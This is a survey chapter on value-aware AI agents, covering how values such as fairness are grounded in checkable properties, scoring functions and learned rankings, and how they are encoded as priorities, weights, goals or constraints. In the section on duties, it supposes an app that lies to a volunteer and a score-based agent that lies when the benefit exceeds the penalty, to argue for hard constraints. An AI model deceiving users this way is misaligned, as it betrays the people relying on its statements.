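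To judge the two rules, an agent needs a grounding for liberty, based for example on the share of planned protests that went ahead. The ontology for value-aware agents can store such a property, but its users must choose it. The two communities that used uHelp would have chosen different properties for fairness.

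## Tying value words to observable facts

If a designer replaced the word "fairness" everywhere in an agent's memory with "value 17", the agent would behave the same way. People who read the program understand the word, but the program only compares it with other strings. Links to other values in an ontology aren't enough for the program to determine whether anything that happened was fair. Suppose uHelp's records show that a member asked for help ten times last month and offered it twice. The program can't use these numbers to assess fairness until someone writes a rule specifying how they count for or against it. Such a rule grounds the value in observable facts, and researchers have written these rules in three main forms.

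| Form of grounding | What the designer supplies | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
| Property in a value taxonomy | A condition that a program can check | The volunteers' tasks were evenly divided in May |
| State-scoring function | A formula that turns a state into a number | Fairness in May was 0.8 |
| Weak order | A ranking of options for each value, with ties allowed | May was at least as fair as June |

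### Properties at the bottom of a taxonomy

Osman and d'Inverno define a value taxonomy as a graph V = (N, E, I). Each node in N is either a label, such as "reciprocity", or a property that a program can check in a given state. Each edge in E runs from a more general node to a more specific one, and no path leads back to its starting point. The function I gives each node's importance or leaves that importance undefined.

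A node can have several parents. "Equal treatment", for instance, is a more specific form of both "social justice" and "equality". Property nodes cannot have children, a restriction Osman and d'Inverno chose for simplicity. Without it, a program would have to check that a general property covers the more specific ones below it, and designers would have to decide whether a property's depth in the graph affects its weight.

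The fairness taxonomy for uHelp appears in its fullest form in a longer paper by Osman and d’Inverno (2024), *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*. It has two main branches:

| Branch of fairness | More specific idea | Property, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Balanced give and take | p1: a member's requests are in proportion to her offers of help |
| Reciprocity | Balanced give and take | p2: her requests are in proportion to the times she was chosen to help |
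| Fair treatment | Balanced division of labour | p3: tasks are spread evenly among the volunteers |
| Fair treatment | Fair reward | None yet |

The graph grew as the app reached new users. The community of single mothers needed only the reciprocity branch, and the designers added the division of labour after talking to the community that supports older people. Osman and d'Inverno also imagine how experience could lead the designers to add a property. Suppose they start with p2, and some members keep offering help but nobody chooses them. The app would treat these members as takers and stop them from asking for help, so the designers would add p1, which gives credit for offers.

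"Fair reward" reflects the idea that some tasks are more demanding than others. It has no property, so it cannot affect the program's results. Readers can at least see this omission in the graph, which they could not in a list of formulas.

To adapt the taxonomy to a community, the designers keep the nodes and change their importance. In Osman and d'Inverno's example, importance runs from −1 for opposition to 1 for the strongest support:

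| Property | Single mothers, after seeing the new branch | Community supporting older people |
|---|---|---|
| p1: requests and offers | 0.8 | 0 |
| p2: requests and help given | 0 | 0 |
| p3: division of tasks | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Setting a property's importance to zero switches it off. The two communities can therefore share one graph even though they understand fairness differently, and the single mothers can adopt an idea that arose elsewhere. But the graph stores a difference in meaning as a difference in importance. A zero for p1 could mean that reciprocity isn't part of fairness, or that it is but doesn't matter in this community. Anyone comparing the communities' priorities would need to know which meaning applies.

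Contexts must also be tied to observable facts. In the longer paper, Osman and d'Inverno suggest defining a context by a set of properties, so that the program detects the context when all of them hold. This is easy if each community has its own user group, but harder if a single mother also uses her account to find help for her elderly father.

### Functions that score states

A second option is to write a formula that assigns each state a number for each value. Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra use such formulas to compare systems of norms. According to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, Montes and Sierra judge norms by the outcomes they permit and use the formula to express what the value means in the domain.

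A designer could score equality as one minus the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person has everything. A town of four residents with wealth of 10, 20, 30 and 40 would then score 0.75. If the town taxes everyone a fifth of their wealth and divides the proceeds equally, the residents end up with 13, 21, 29 and 37, and the score rises to 0.80, so the tax promotes equality under this definition.

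The formula also settles questions that the word "equality" leaves open. Here are two other tax plans with the same total wealth:

| Plan | Wealth afterwards | One minus the Gini index | Richest resident's wealth divided by poorest's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 30, 30, 30 | 0.85 | 3.0 |
| B | 15, 15, 35, 35 | 0.80 | 2.3 |

Suppose a town is comparing two plans. Plan A is more equal by the Gini index, which measures the overall spread, and plan B is more equal by the gap between the richest and poorest residents. Both formulas are correct, so the town has to decide which measure better fits what it means by equality. If it doesn't, whoever writes the code will make that decision.

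State-scoring functions and properties overlap. A property that is only true or false, such as "the Gini index is below 0.3", would rate both plans as equally good, but Osman and d'Inverno also let a property be satisfied to a degree, which makes it a scoring function with a threshold. Their taxonomy also records which idea each formula is supposed to express.

### A ranking for each value

People often find it easier to compare two options than to give either a number. A doctor may be sure that one treatment plan respects a patient's autonomy more than another without being able to say how much more. In their 2025 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore define the grounding of a set of values as a set of weak orders, one for each value. For a value v, the statement e ≼ᵥ e′ means that option e′ is at least as well aligned with v as option e. A function Aᵥ represents this order if

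e ≼ᵥ e′ exactly when Aᵥ(e) ≤ Aᵥ(e′).

The ranked items may be options, such as train routes, or outcomes, such as a policy's effects on society. In the 2026 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues reverse the definition, starting with the function and deriving the ranking from it. This suits trips made up of many stretches of road, because a program can add up numbers for the stretches but not rankings.

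A program can learn such a function from people's comparisons. The 2025 method uses the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that a person judges e better than e′:

P(e better than e′) = exp(Aᵥ(e)) / (exp(Aᵥ(e)) + exp(Aᵥ(e′)))

A lead of one point gives a probability of 73%, and equal scores give 50%. The program adjusts the scores until the predicted judgements fit the recorded ones.

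Many functions represent the same ordering of options, and the choice between them can matter. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show this with three abstract options, which could be routes scored for speed and sustainability. For example, a traveller might prefer route 1 to route 2 and route 2 to route 3, with a weight of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for sustainability.

| Route | Speed | Sustainability, version A | Sustainability, version B | Total with A | Total with B |
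|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Both versions rank the routes identically for sustainability, so both correctly ground the same weak order. However, only version A reproduces the traveller's overall ranking. No weights can make version B do so, because putting route 1 above route 2 requires a larger weight on speed than on sustainability, while putting route 2 above route 3 requires the reverse.

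Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that a program should learn people's priorities together with the grounding, the numbers that are supposed to express what a value means. This helps the program find a set of numbers that works, but it also lets people's overall choices influence the grounding.

### Finding errors with extreme cases

A grounding can run without any fault and still measure the opposite of the value. uHelp's property p1 is an example. Osman and d'Inverno explain it as the requirement that members do not ask for more help than they volunteer, but the formula they print is

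p1: requests / offers > 1

A member satisfies this condition only if she asks for help more often than she offers it. The correct version, in which she offers help more often than she asks for it, appears as an example in the paper's definition of a property node.

The formula for the degree of satisfaction has the same problem. With R for the ratio of requests to offers, and R_max for the highest ratio the designer allows, it is

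- (R − 1) / (R_max − 1) if R is greater than 1
- R − 1 otherwise.

An example with three imaginary members is enough to show the error. The table uses a maximum ratio of 10 and includes two possible fixes. One reverses the sign of the score, and the other divides offers by requests instead of requests by offers.

| Member | Requests | Offers | As printed | Sign reversed | Fraction inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
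| Mostly asks | 10 | 2 | +0.44 | −0.44 | −0.80 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly gives | 2 | 10 | −0.80 | +0.80 | +0.44 |

As printed, the formula favours the greedy members whom the single mothers wanted to discourage. The version by Osman and d'Inverno in the 2024 proceedings of AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, contains the same condition and scoring formula, as does a revision from February 2026. The longer paper repeats the condition. The mistake is probably a slip in notation, since the score for p3 correctly runs from 1 for a perfectly even division of tasks to −1 for the most uneven one. But an engineer who copied p1 into an app would reproduce the error.

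The balanced member would not have exposed the error, because she scores 0 whichever way round the formula is written. In a community where most people give about as much as they take, most scores would be close to 0 and nothing would look wrong. A tester therefore needs cases with an obvious right answer, and should write that answer down before running the program.

Both repairs put the three members in the right order, but they give the greedy member different scores. Her score also depends on the maximum ratio, which Osman and d'Inverno leave to the designer. With the sign reversed, raising the maximum from 10 to 100 changes her score from −0.44 to −0.04, although her behaviour is the same. This does not matter if the app only ranks members, but if it bars anyone who scores below −0.3 from asking for help, she would be barred with a maximum of 10 and not with a maximum of 100.

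Other extreme cases show where the wording itself is unclear:

- A member who has asked for help but never offered it has no score, because the program would have to divide by zero. With the fraction inverted, the same happens to a member who has offered help but never asked.
- A member who mostly gives does better than a balanced one under either repair. This fits the rule against asking for more than one offers, but not the phrase "balanced give and take".
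- If the program adds up requests and offers for the whole community, the member who mostly asks and the one who mostly gives cancel out. Together they have 12 requests and 12 offers, so the community looks balanced.
- If nobody does any tasks, every volunteer has the same workload. Taken literally, p3's description would make a community in which nobody helps anyone perfectly fair.

Checking the range of the numbers can also reveal errors. The scores for p1 and p3 can be as low as −1, but the formula that combines them into a degree of alignment assumes they lie between 0 and 1.

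### When a proxy misses part of the value

Testing extreme cases works when the tester already knows the right answer. It is less useful when the formula measures something real but leaves out part of the value, because the tester may overlook the same part. For example, p3 counts tasks, so a volunteer who lends a neighbour some chairs is treated as having the same workload as one who stays up all night with a sick man. Someone might have noticed this from the "fair reward" node, but only if they asked why it had no property.

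In their 2026 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make a similar simplification for car trips. They ground sustainability in fuel consumption, and assume that consumption depends on the type of road and not on how the person drives. This is reasonable for comparing routes, but if a designer used the same grounding to compare drivers, someone who accelerates hard at every junction would appear as sustainable as a careful driver on the same road.

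A learned grounding can also reflect things that have little to do with the value. The 2025 paper tests its method on survey data from Switzerland, in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the time between trains). Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort guided the choices. They grounded the first two in travel time and cost. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In the 28% of cases where neither route had both, they put no constraint on how the program scored comfort.

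When the program fitted a single value system to all 388 people, it put almost all the weight on comfort, and the result matched 81% of the average person's choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the program may have exploited the undefined cases. Because it had access to each route's cost and travel time when it scored comfort, it could have given a higher "comfort" score in those cases to whichever route people chose, perhaps because that route was cheaper. The "comfort" value would then partly represent whatever people prefer.

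The program reproduced the researchers' definitions perfectly, but its learned comfort function could still be measuring something besides comfort in cases those definitions don't cover. Researchers could test this directly by giving the function two routes that differ only in price. If the cheaper route gets a higher comfort score, the function isn't measuring only comfort.

The problem also makes the later results harder to interpret. When the program sorted travellers into three groups, it assigned about 262 people to one that cared almost entirely about comfort, but nobody asked them whether they would call their reason comfort. The other two groups make sense, since business travellers were overrepresented in the one that valued time and shoppers in the one that valued low cost.

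### Who decides what a value means

Osman and d'Inverno have the people affected agree on the abstract ideas and engineers write the properties. This is practical because few uHelp members could write a formula for how evenly tasks are distributed. But the members approve a phrase such as "balanced give and take" and never see the inequality that replaces it. An engineer can then make an error like the one in p1 after the members have left the discussion. The engineers could show the members a few imaginary records, ask which are fair, and compare their answers with the program's.

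Who has the authority to decide also varies by setting. Osman and d'Inverno suggest that a company might define the values for an assistive robot, an elected board of doctors might define them for a hospital, and uHelp's members might vote. Even where an institution supplies the values, people may want others. Doctors at the hospital in Barcelona started from the four established principles of medical ethics, but Osman and d'Inverno report that cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life came up in discussion. They also found that firefighters in Costa Rica had very different values from those in Catalonia.

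How a group should agree on a whole taxonomy remains an open question. Osman and d'Inverno show how a group of three could merge its members' importance ratings for the properties into a collective rating. Members can rate p1 as unimportant, but they cannot use the ratings to object that p1 is the wrong way to measure reciprocity.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that a society shares one grounding of values. They argue that people who grow up together absorb a common understanding of values through socialisation. They concede that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies, and propose learning a separate meaning for each person as future work.

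Separate groundings also make it harder to infer values from behavior. Suppose a resident says she cares about sustainability but drives to work. With a common grounding, we can infer that sustainability has a low weight for her. If she can also have her own grounding, she may instead believe that her full car is greener than a half-empty bus, and her choice fits both explanations. Asking her which option is greener would show which explanation is right, but more observations of her commute would not.

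Groups and individuals can also hold different taxonomies. In Osman and d'Inverno's model, an agent can store its own taxonomy, the community's, and the one it believes another person holds. An assistant could then tell a community member that her request is fair by her own definition but likely to annoy the others. It would still need a rule for which taxonomy to follow when it acts.

### Duties attached to actions

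Suppose the uHelp app tells a volunteer that nobody else can drive an old man to his doctor, although two others have offered. The volunteer agrees, the man gets to his appointment, and the workload stays even. A function that scores only the resulting state for fairness and care would rate this deception as highly as an honest request.

Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy includes properties of the action itself, such as "lying is never acceptable", which would distinguish the two requests. The designer must choose a language that can express such a rule, and Osman and d'Inverno's examples use only simple conditions. Taxes raise the same problem. If a town reaches an equal distribution by seizing the property of an unpopular minority, the Gini index will be just as low as after a tax that everyone voted for.

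A designer who prefers to score states could include history in each state, so that "the man is at the doctor's" and "the man is at the doctor's because the app lied" become different states. This works for every wrong that someone thought to record. It also makes the model larger, because the program must distinguish situations that look the same now but have different recorded histories.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe their model as consequentialist, with no ethical rules that apply regardless of the result. But its rewards depend on the action as well as the state, so a designer could subtract points for a lie. A large enough benefit would still outweigh that penalty. If a lie loses 5 points and getting the man to his doctor gains 8, the program will lie. A larger penalty would prevent this lie, but to prevent every lie this way, the designer would have to know the greatest benefit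 that can ever occur. To enforce a duty without exception, the program has to rule out the action before it compares scores.

### Sharing concepts before values

Every grounding relies on concepts that people may understand differently from how the program defines them. uHelp counts an offer when a member presses a button. A woman who tells her neighbours on the stairs that she is free on Saturdays may consider that an offer too, but uHelp would not count it and could record her as taking help without giving any. Changing the importance of reciprocity would not correct the count.

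*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that a machine must understand how people represent a situation before it can infer what they value in it. For example, a pedestrian who doesn't know what a bike lane is may stand in one while waiting to cross the road. An observer who assumes the pedestrian understands the markings might conclude that she wants to be hit by a bicycle.

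In the main example, Alice would rather get coffee from a bakery than from a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't know the building is open, she goes to the restaurant. A program that infers her preferences from her route, and assumes she has the same map information as the program, will conclude that she prefers fast food.

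A program can avoid this by treating her knowledge as uncertain too. Suppose it starts with even odds on which place Alice prefers and on whether she knows about the building, and assumes she always goes to her favourite among the places she thinks she can reach.

| Alice prefers | Knows about the building | Goes to the restaurant when the bakery is in the courtyard | Goes to the bakery when it is on an open street |
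|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bakery | No | Yes | Yes |
| Restaurant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restaurant | No | Yes | No |

Seeing her at the restaurant rules out only the first row, which leaves a one-in-three chance that she prefers the bakery. If she later goes to a bakery on an open street, only the second row remains, so the program can infer both what she prefers and what she had failed to notice.

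Rane and colleagues also calculate how bad the mistake can be. They use T for how the world really works and T̃ for the simplified version in which the person plans. If a program learns from her behaviour but ignores T̃, the loss in performance is at most

γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² × the largest difference between T and T̃

Here |R|max is the largest possible reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones. If |R|max is 1, the factor in front of the difference is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 90 when γ is 0.9. A small misunderstanding can therefore do far more damage in long-term planning. The formula gives a worst case, so it doesn't show how large the loss usually is.

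To see whether the problem occurs in practice, Rane and colleagues simulated walkers in three mazes with two goals, pink and yellow. Some walkers noticed the shortcuts through the walls and others treated them as solid. A walker who preferred pink but hadn't noticed the shortcuts could reach it in only one of the three mazes. A program that modelled only preferences wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that this walker preferred yellow. A program that also modelled whether the walker had noticed the shortcuts inferred the preference for pink. The judgements of 100 people who watched the same routes were closer to those of the second program.

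The experiment supports the claim that ignoring people's concepts can lead to wrong conclusions about their values. It provides less evidence about how easily a program can discover those concepts, because the successful program already knew the one thing that a walker might have missed. A real resident may be unaware of a bus route, misread a timetable and have her own idea of what counts as an offer of help. The more such possibilities a program allows for, the more explanations will fit the same behaviour. The mazes also do not test disagreement about the meaning of a value word. For example, two uHelp members could agree on every request and offer in the records and still disagree about whether those requests and offers were fair.

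## Encoding values as orderings, utilities, goals or constraints

To choose how a commuter should get to work, a travel assistant needs her priorities in a form that a decision rule can use. This is true even if she and the engineer who builds the assistant agree on what sustainability and comfort mean and on how well each option serves those values. The four main forms are an order of importance, a set of weights or a learned utility, goals to maintain, and limits that no option may break.

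The scores in this invented example run from 0 to 1 and come from some agreed grounding.

| Option | Sustainability | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 1.0 | 0 |
| Train | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Car | 0 | 1.0 |

With the same scores, different encodings lead to different trips:

| Encoding | Rule in this example | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Order of importance | Sustainability first | Bus |
| Order of importance | Comfort first | Car |
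| Weighted sum | Equal weights | Train (0.6, against 0.5 for the bus and 0.5 for the car) |
| Goals to maintain | Serve whichever value has fallen furthest behind | Any of the three, depending on recent trips |
| Limit | Most comfort with sustainability at least 0.5 | Train |

### An order of importance

An order of importance records only which values matter more than others. The usual decision rule is strict priority, which compares the options on the most important value and uses the next value only to break a tie. This needs very little data, just the commuter's ranking of her values and the grounding's ranking of the options for each value.

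Strict priority can never pick the train here, because it only selects options that are best, or tied for best, on the leading value, and the train is second on both values. If sustainability comes first, the bus beats the train by 1.0 to 0.6, and comfort doesn't count because there is no tie to break. If comfort comes first, the car beats the train by the same margin. The train would still lose if both its scores rose to 0.99. The typical failure of this encoding is that a tiny gain on the leading value outweighs any loss on the others.

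Many formal models use even less information, recording only whether an action *promotes* a value (serves it) or *demotes* it (sets it back). The idea has roots in the study of legal argument. According to *Persuasion in Practical Argument* (2003), a judge can justify preferring one side's argument by citing the values that a decision for that side would promote.

*Value-based Practical Reasoning* (Luo, Liao and Gabbay, 2022) applies this idea to plans. Its value-based transition system consists of states and actions, a ranking of values that permits ties, and labels for the steps that promote or demote a value. In the paper's example, a robot that has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy ranks safety above keeping itself in good condition, and ranks both above privacy.

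| Plan | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut through the neighbour's garden | – | Privacy |
| Take the normal path and cross the road away from the crosswalk | Privacy | Safety |
| Take the normal path, use the crosswalk and step into water | Privacy, safety | Good condition |

Each value that a plan promotes gives an argument for it, and each value that it demotes gives an argument against it. Arguments for different plans attack each other, and so do arguments for and against the same plan. An attack fails if the attacking argument's value is less important than the value of the argument it targets. The robot takes the crosswalk, even though it gets wet, because safety is more important than its condition. Luo and colleagues prove that the most important value always prevails under these rules.

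The result depends heavily on the labels. Suppose the designer sees using a crosswalk as normal, and so doesn't label it as promoting safety. Privacy is then the only argument for the crosswalk plan, and the objection about getting wet defeats it. The safety objection still rules out crossing elsewhere, and no argument supports the garden plan. The robot therefore has no justified plan and doesn't fetch the medicine, even though the streets and its priorities haven't changed.

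Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues (2009), in *Practical Reasoning Using Values*, object to models that simply assume such labels, since people can interpret an abstract value in many ways. They instead define values as preferences and provide patterns of argument for debating whether something promotes a value. The point of comparison is open to debate, for example, because taking the train promotes sustainability for someone who usually drives but demotes it for someone who usually takes the bus.

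Labels also leave out how much an option promotes a value. If scores above 0.5 count as promotion and scores below 0.5 as demotion, the bus and the train both promote sustainability, although the bus scores 1.0 and the train 0.6. Strict priority would then break the tie by comfort and choose the train, whereas with the original scores it would choose the bus. Luo and colleagues' method doesn't break the tie, because the two arguments from sustainability defeat each other and comfort ranks too low to affect the result. Both trips are justified under the method's more permissive standards for accepting arguments, and neither is justified under its strictest standard.

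### Weights and learned utilities

A weighted sum multiplies an option's score on each value by the importance of that value and adds the results. The agent chooses the option with the highest total. If sustainability has weight *w* and comfort has weight 1 − *w*, the bus scores *w*, the car scores 1 − *w*, and the train always scores 0.6. The agent chooses the train whenever *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6.

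The designer now needs numbers for both the scores and the weights, and the numbers have to be comparable across values. Even then, no weights will select certain compromises. If the train scored 0.45 on both values, its total would be 0.45 whatever the weights, while either the bus or the car would always reach at least 0.5. A commuter who would rather have a bit of both values than all of one could instead express this as a limit, by requiring at least 0.4 on each.

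Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fitted a single weighted sum of three values to all the travellers in the Swiss train survey, and it matched about 81% of their choices. When they fixed the scoring of each value first and fitted the weights afterwards, the match fell to 75%. A network that was free to ignore the three values matched 96%, but its scores agreed with the definitions of the values in about half the cases or fewer. They conclude that people's choices are too complex for linear weights over a few easily understood values. A designer who wants the weights for explanation has to accept some loss of accuracy.

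A program can also learn a *utility function*, which maps any description of an option to a number. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built the VALUENET data set, which is separate from the ontology of the same name, for this purpose. They used keywords to select 21,374 short scenarios from a collection about social norms. Paid workers then judged each scenario from the viewpoint of one of Schwartz's ten values. For example, they judged whether someone who values benevolence would do or say "today I buried and mourned a rat".

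Qiu and colleagues converted the answers "yes", "unrelated" and "no" into utilities of +1, 0 and −1. They had four workers judge each scenario, with moderate agreement (kappa = 0.48), and kept only the scenarios on which at least three agreed. The utilities therefore represent only widely shared attitudes and, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, only those of English speakers in North America. They also don't measure degree, so mourning a rat and donating a kidney could both get +1 for benevolence.

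BERT, a small language model, was trained to predict the utilities and gave the right answer for 61% of the test scenarios. Its accuracy was 60% for tradition but only 35% for power, which is close to chance with three possible answers. BART, another model, has a higher reported accuracy of 67% but a reported recall of zero for "no". These two figures cannot both be right, because the other models' results imply that about half the correct answers were "no", and a model that missed all of those could not have reached 67%.

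*Towards Socially Intelligent Agents with Mental State Transition and Human Value* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) used the learned utility function in an agent that predicts what characters in a text-based fantasy game will do. The agent first excludes impossible actions, such as giving away a crown that the character doesn't have. A general model then picks the three most likely actions, and the utility function reorders them to suit the character. Reordering raised prediction accuracy from 54.5% to 56.4% in familiar settings and from 55.4% to 57.5% in new ones. People reached 62% and 72% on a subset of the data. The gain is small, but the utility function could only choose among three actions.

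The function scores a description of the character on each value *v* to obtain her priorities, *f*ᵥ(*p*), and scores each action *a* in the same way. The paper defines the utility of an action as the distance between the two sets of scores:

u(a) = √ Σᵥ (fᵥ(p) − fᵥ(a))²

As printed, this formula is the wrong way round, because *u* increases with distance and the paper describes the decision as maximising utility. A character who cares only about comfort would have priorities of 0 for sustainability and 1 for comfort. The car is at distance 0 from her and the bus at distance 1.41, so she would choose the bus if she maximised *u*. The improved accuracy suggests that the program itself selects options at small distances.

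Preferring small distances can also make an agent reject a better option. Suppose a commuter's priorities are 0.6 for each value, and a new electric tram scores 0.9 on both. The train is at distance 0 and the tram at distance 0.42, so the agent takes the train even though the tram is better on both values. A weighted sum with positive weights would always rank the tram higher. Matching a person's profile is therefore a poor way to choose on their behalf, though it is a reasonable way to predict how a character will talk.

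### Goals to maintain

Because values have no end point, *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) treats them as levels that an agent has to maintain. An agent that stored sustainability as an ordinary goal would stop pursuing it after the first green trip. The paper uses belief-desire-intention agents, which pursue their goals by choosing from a library of ready-made plans.

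Each value has a target, T(v), and a current level, S(v). Plans raise or lower the levels, which otherwise decline over time. The current importance of a value is

CI(v) = sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v))

Here sal(v, g) is the value's *salience*, or how relevant it is to the goal *g*, and *f* determines how importance grows as the level falls below the target. The agent selects plans by a weighted sum whose weights depend on the goals and change from day to day.

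Suppose both of the commuter's targets are 1.0, both values are equally salient, and each value's importance equals how far its level falls below the target. Each trip adds its scores to the levels, which halve overnight. She drove all last week.

| Morning | Sustainability level | Comfort level | Shortfalls | Totals for bus, train, car | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.80, 0.48, 0 | Bus |
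| Tuesday | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.40, 0.54, 0.50 | Train |

If she had taken the bus all last week instead, and the two levels were reversed, she would drive on Monday. Neither a fixed order nor fixed weights can produce this pattern. Cranefield and colleagues want to reproduce it because people make such adjustments. In their example, someone who is trying to lose weight eats cake on his birthday but walks to the shop to buy it.

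The main scenario is a robot that arranges meals for an older person. Walking to the local pizzeria adds 4 points to her health and 10 to sustainability, while driving there adds 7 to sustainability and nothing to health. She can walk only in good weather, which has a 50% probability. Before checking the weather, the robot can therefore expect the journey to add 2 points to health and 8.5 to sustainability.

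Somebody has to supply all these numbers, as well as the targets, the salience of each value and the rate of decline, which Cranefield and colleagues leave open. The choice of *f* also needs care, because if importance were the target minus the level, it would turn negative once the level exceeded the target, and the agent would look for ways to pollute.

A more basic problem is that acting on a value makes it matter less to the agent afterwards. After enough green trips, sustainability has no current importance, and the agent will drive even if the car is only slightly more comfortable. This may be acceptable for comfort or a preference for pizza, but an agent that represented honesty this way could lie once it had been honest often enough.

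### Limits no option may break

A constraint forbids some options, and the agent chooses among the rest by some other rule. If sustainability must be at least 0.5, the car is excluded, and the agent chooses the train over the bus because it is more comfortable. The designer needs a test and a threshold for each constrained value, and a rule for choosing among the permitted options.

This suits duties without exceptions, such as never lying. It also matches a common account of rational choice, in which a person first rules out what is financially, legally, physically or emotionally impossible and then picks what she likes best. The 2021 paper on the fantasy game follows this account.

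An objection in Luo and colleagues' system can resemble a constraint, except that a more important value can override it, as when the robot stepped into the water. Only an objection based on the most important value works as a veto, and an argument from an equally important value can still counter it.

A small change in the limit can change the choice. The commuter takes the train with any limit above 0 and up to 0.6, but with a limit of 0.61 she takes the bus. Improvement above the limit doesn't affect the choice. If a cleaner engine raised the car's sustainability to 0.5, she would drive, although the train would still be greener.

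A strict limit can also leave the agent with no permitted way to reach its goal. If the bus and the train are cancelled, the car is the only way to get to work, and the limit forbids it. The designer has to decide in advance whether the agent should stay at home, relax the limit or ask.

Uncertainty makes this more likely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a diesel coach with a sustainability score of 0.3 will replace the train. If every possible outcome must score at least 0.5, the train is forbidden. If only the average must reach 0.5, the train is allowed, because its average is 0.597. Using the average seems sensible for sustainability, but for a patient's safety it could permit a small risk of disaster.

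### When values conflict

All four encodings can resolve a conflict between values without recording which values conflict. Chhogyal and colleagues propose a way to detect such conflicts before considering any particular action. They define an inherently conflicting pair as two values that always move in opposite directions if they move at all, such as a free market economy and a regulated economy. A set of values is inconsistent if it contains such a pair, and two people's sets conflict if each contains a different value from such a pair. A program can check for both using a list of the pairs.

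In their view, not every value is paired with an opposite. A healthy lifestyle, for instance, has none, because nobody would hold "unhealthy lifestyle" as a value.

But whether two values conflict inherently depends on which options the model contains. Suppose the state is the commuter's current means of transport, the action is switching to another, and every switch among the bus, the train and the car raises either sustainability or comfort and lowers the other. The two values then conflict inherently in this model, so a commuter who cares about both has an inconsistent set of values. If the town builds an electric tram, switching to it from the train raises both, and the same set becomes consistent. A designer who checked consistency on the smaller model might delete a value when the problem was a lack of good options.

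Cranefield and colleagues' model, by contrast, does not allow conflicting values to be important at the same time. This rule would exclude a commuter for whom a week on crowded diesel coaches has made both sustainability and comfort important, even though she is the person for whom the train makes most sense.

### Priorities that change with the situation

The commuter may put comfort first when she is travelling to a client and sustainability first on a day out. Fixed weights can't represent both. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, propose a *contextual value system*, in which a person's weights depend on the context *c* while everyone shares the same grounding:

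A(c, e) = Σᵥ wᵥ(c) · Aᵥ(e)

If her weight for sustainability is 0.3 on business trips and 0.7 on days out, the car scores highest on business trips and the bus on days out, each with a weighted total of 0.7. The three options' scores on each value stay the same, so the whole change in the model comes from her priorities. In each context the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so she can ignore a value but not oppose it.

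To learn the weights, a program would need each person's choices, a description of each choice's context, and experts' comparisons of the options on each value. If the descriptions were detailed enough, it could learn one set of weights for 9:00 and another for 9:01. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt suggest limiting the number of distinct contexts, for instance by grouping similar ones or learning readable rules. They have not yet tested the design on data.

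The Swiss train survey offers only indirect support. About 23% of the travellers in the group that valued time were on business, compared with 9% of all travellers. But each person had the same trip purpose in all nine choices. The survey therefore shows that business travellers and shoppers have different priorities, but it can't show whether one person's priorities change with the purpose of the trip.

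Context can also change what a value means, as a pandemic does for safety in a journey planner. A traveller who then switches from the train to the car may care about safety as much as before. The proposed design would wrongly represent the switch as a change in her weights, because its grounding is the same in every context. Groundings that vary with context are left to future work.

The commuter's recent trips may also explain her choice. If she drives every Friday, Fridays may be a special context for her, which a contextual value system would represent. Four days on the bus may instead have used up her comfort, which Cranefield and colleagues' levels would represent. Observing her on a Friday after a week of driving would help to distinguish the two explanations. She should still drive if the day matters, but take the bus or the train if her recent trips do.

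### Values described in plain text

A designer who builds an agent on a language model can describe values in the agent's instructions instead of encoding them as numbers. The instructions for a commuter's assistant might include the sentence "She cares about sustainability and comfort, and sustainability matters more." This takes a minute to write, and the commuter can check and correct it herself. The description can also include exceptions and reasons that would be hard to put into a formula.

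The sentence fixes which values count and which is more important. It does not fix the choice:

- Under strict priority, she takes the bus.
- With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, she takes the train.
- If the values are levels to maintain and she has taken the bus all week, she may drive.

The text also does not specify the grounding. In the Swiss survey, the researchers' definition of comfort left 28% of the comparisons undecided. The word "comfort" alone settles even less, so a language model has to rely on what it has learned about the word. Likewise, an instruction to "avoid bias" would not show that the two groups in the 2025 CALMA trials meant different things by "bias".

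The wording of an agent's description can also affect its choices. In *ValueNet*, Qiu and colleagues tested chatbots on a collection of conversations in which each speaker has a short written profile, with sentences such as "I like to ski". The collection also includes revised profiles, whose sentences are reworded, more general or more specific. One chatbot picked the correct next reply in 20.2% of cases with the original profiles and in 15.8% with the revised ones. After further training that rewarded it for replies whose values matched the profile, the figures were 21.0% and 18.8%. The revised profiles may contain less useful information, and the chatbot is far weaker than current models, so these results don't show how large the drop would be in current models. But a designer can easily run the same kind of comparison by rewording an agent's description and counting how many of its choices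 change.

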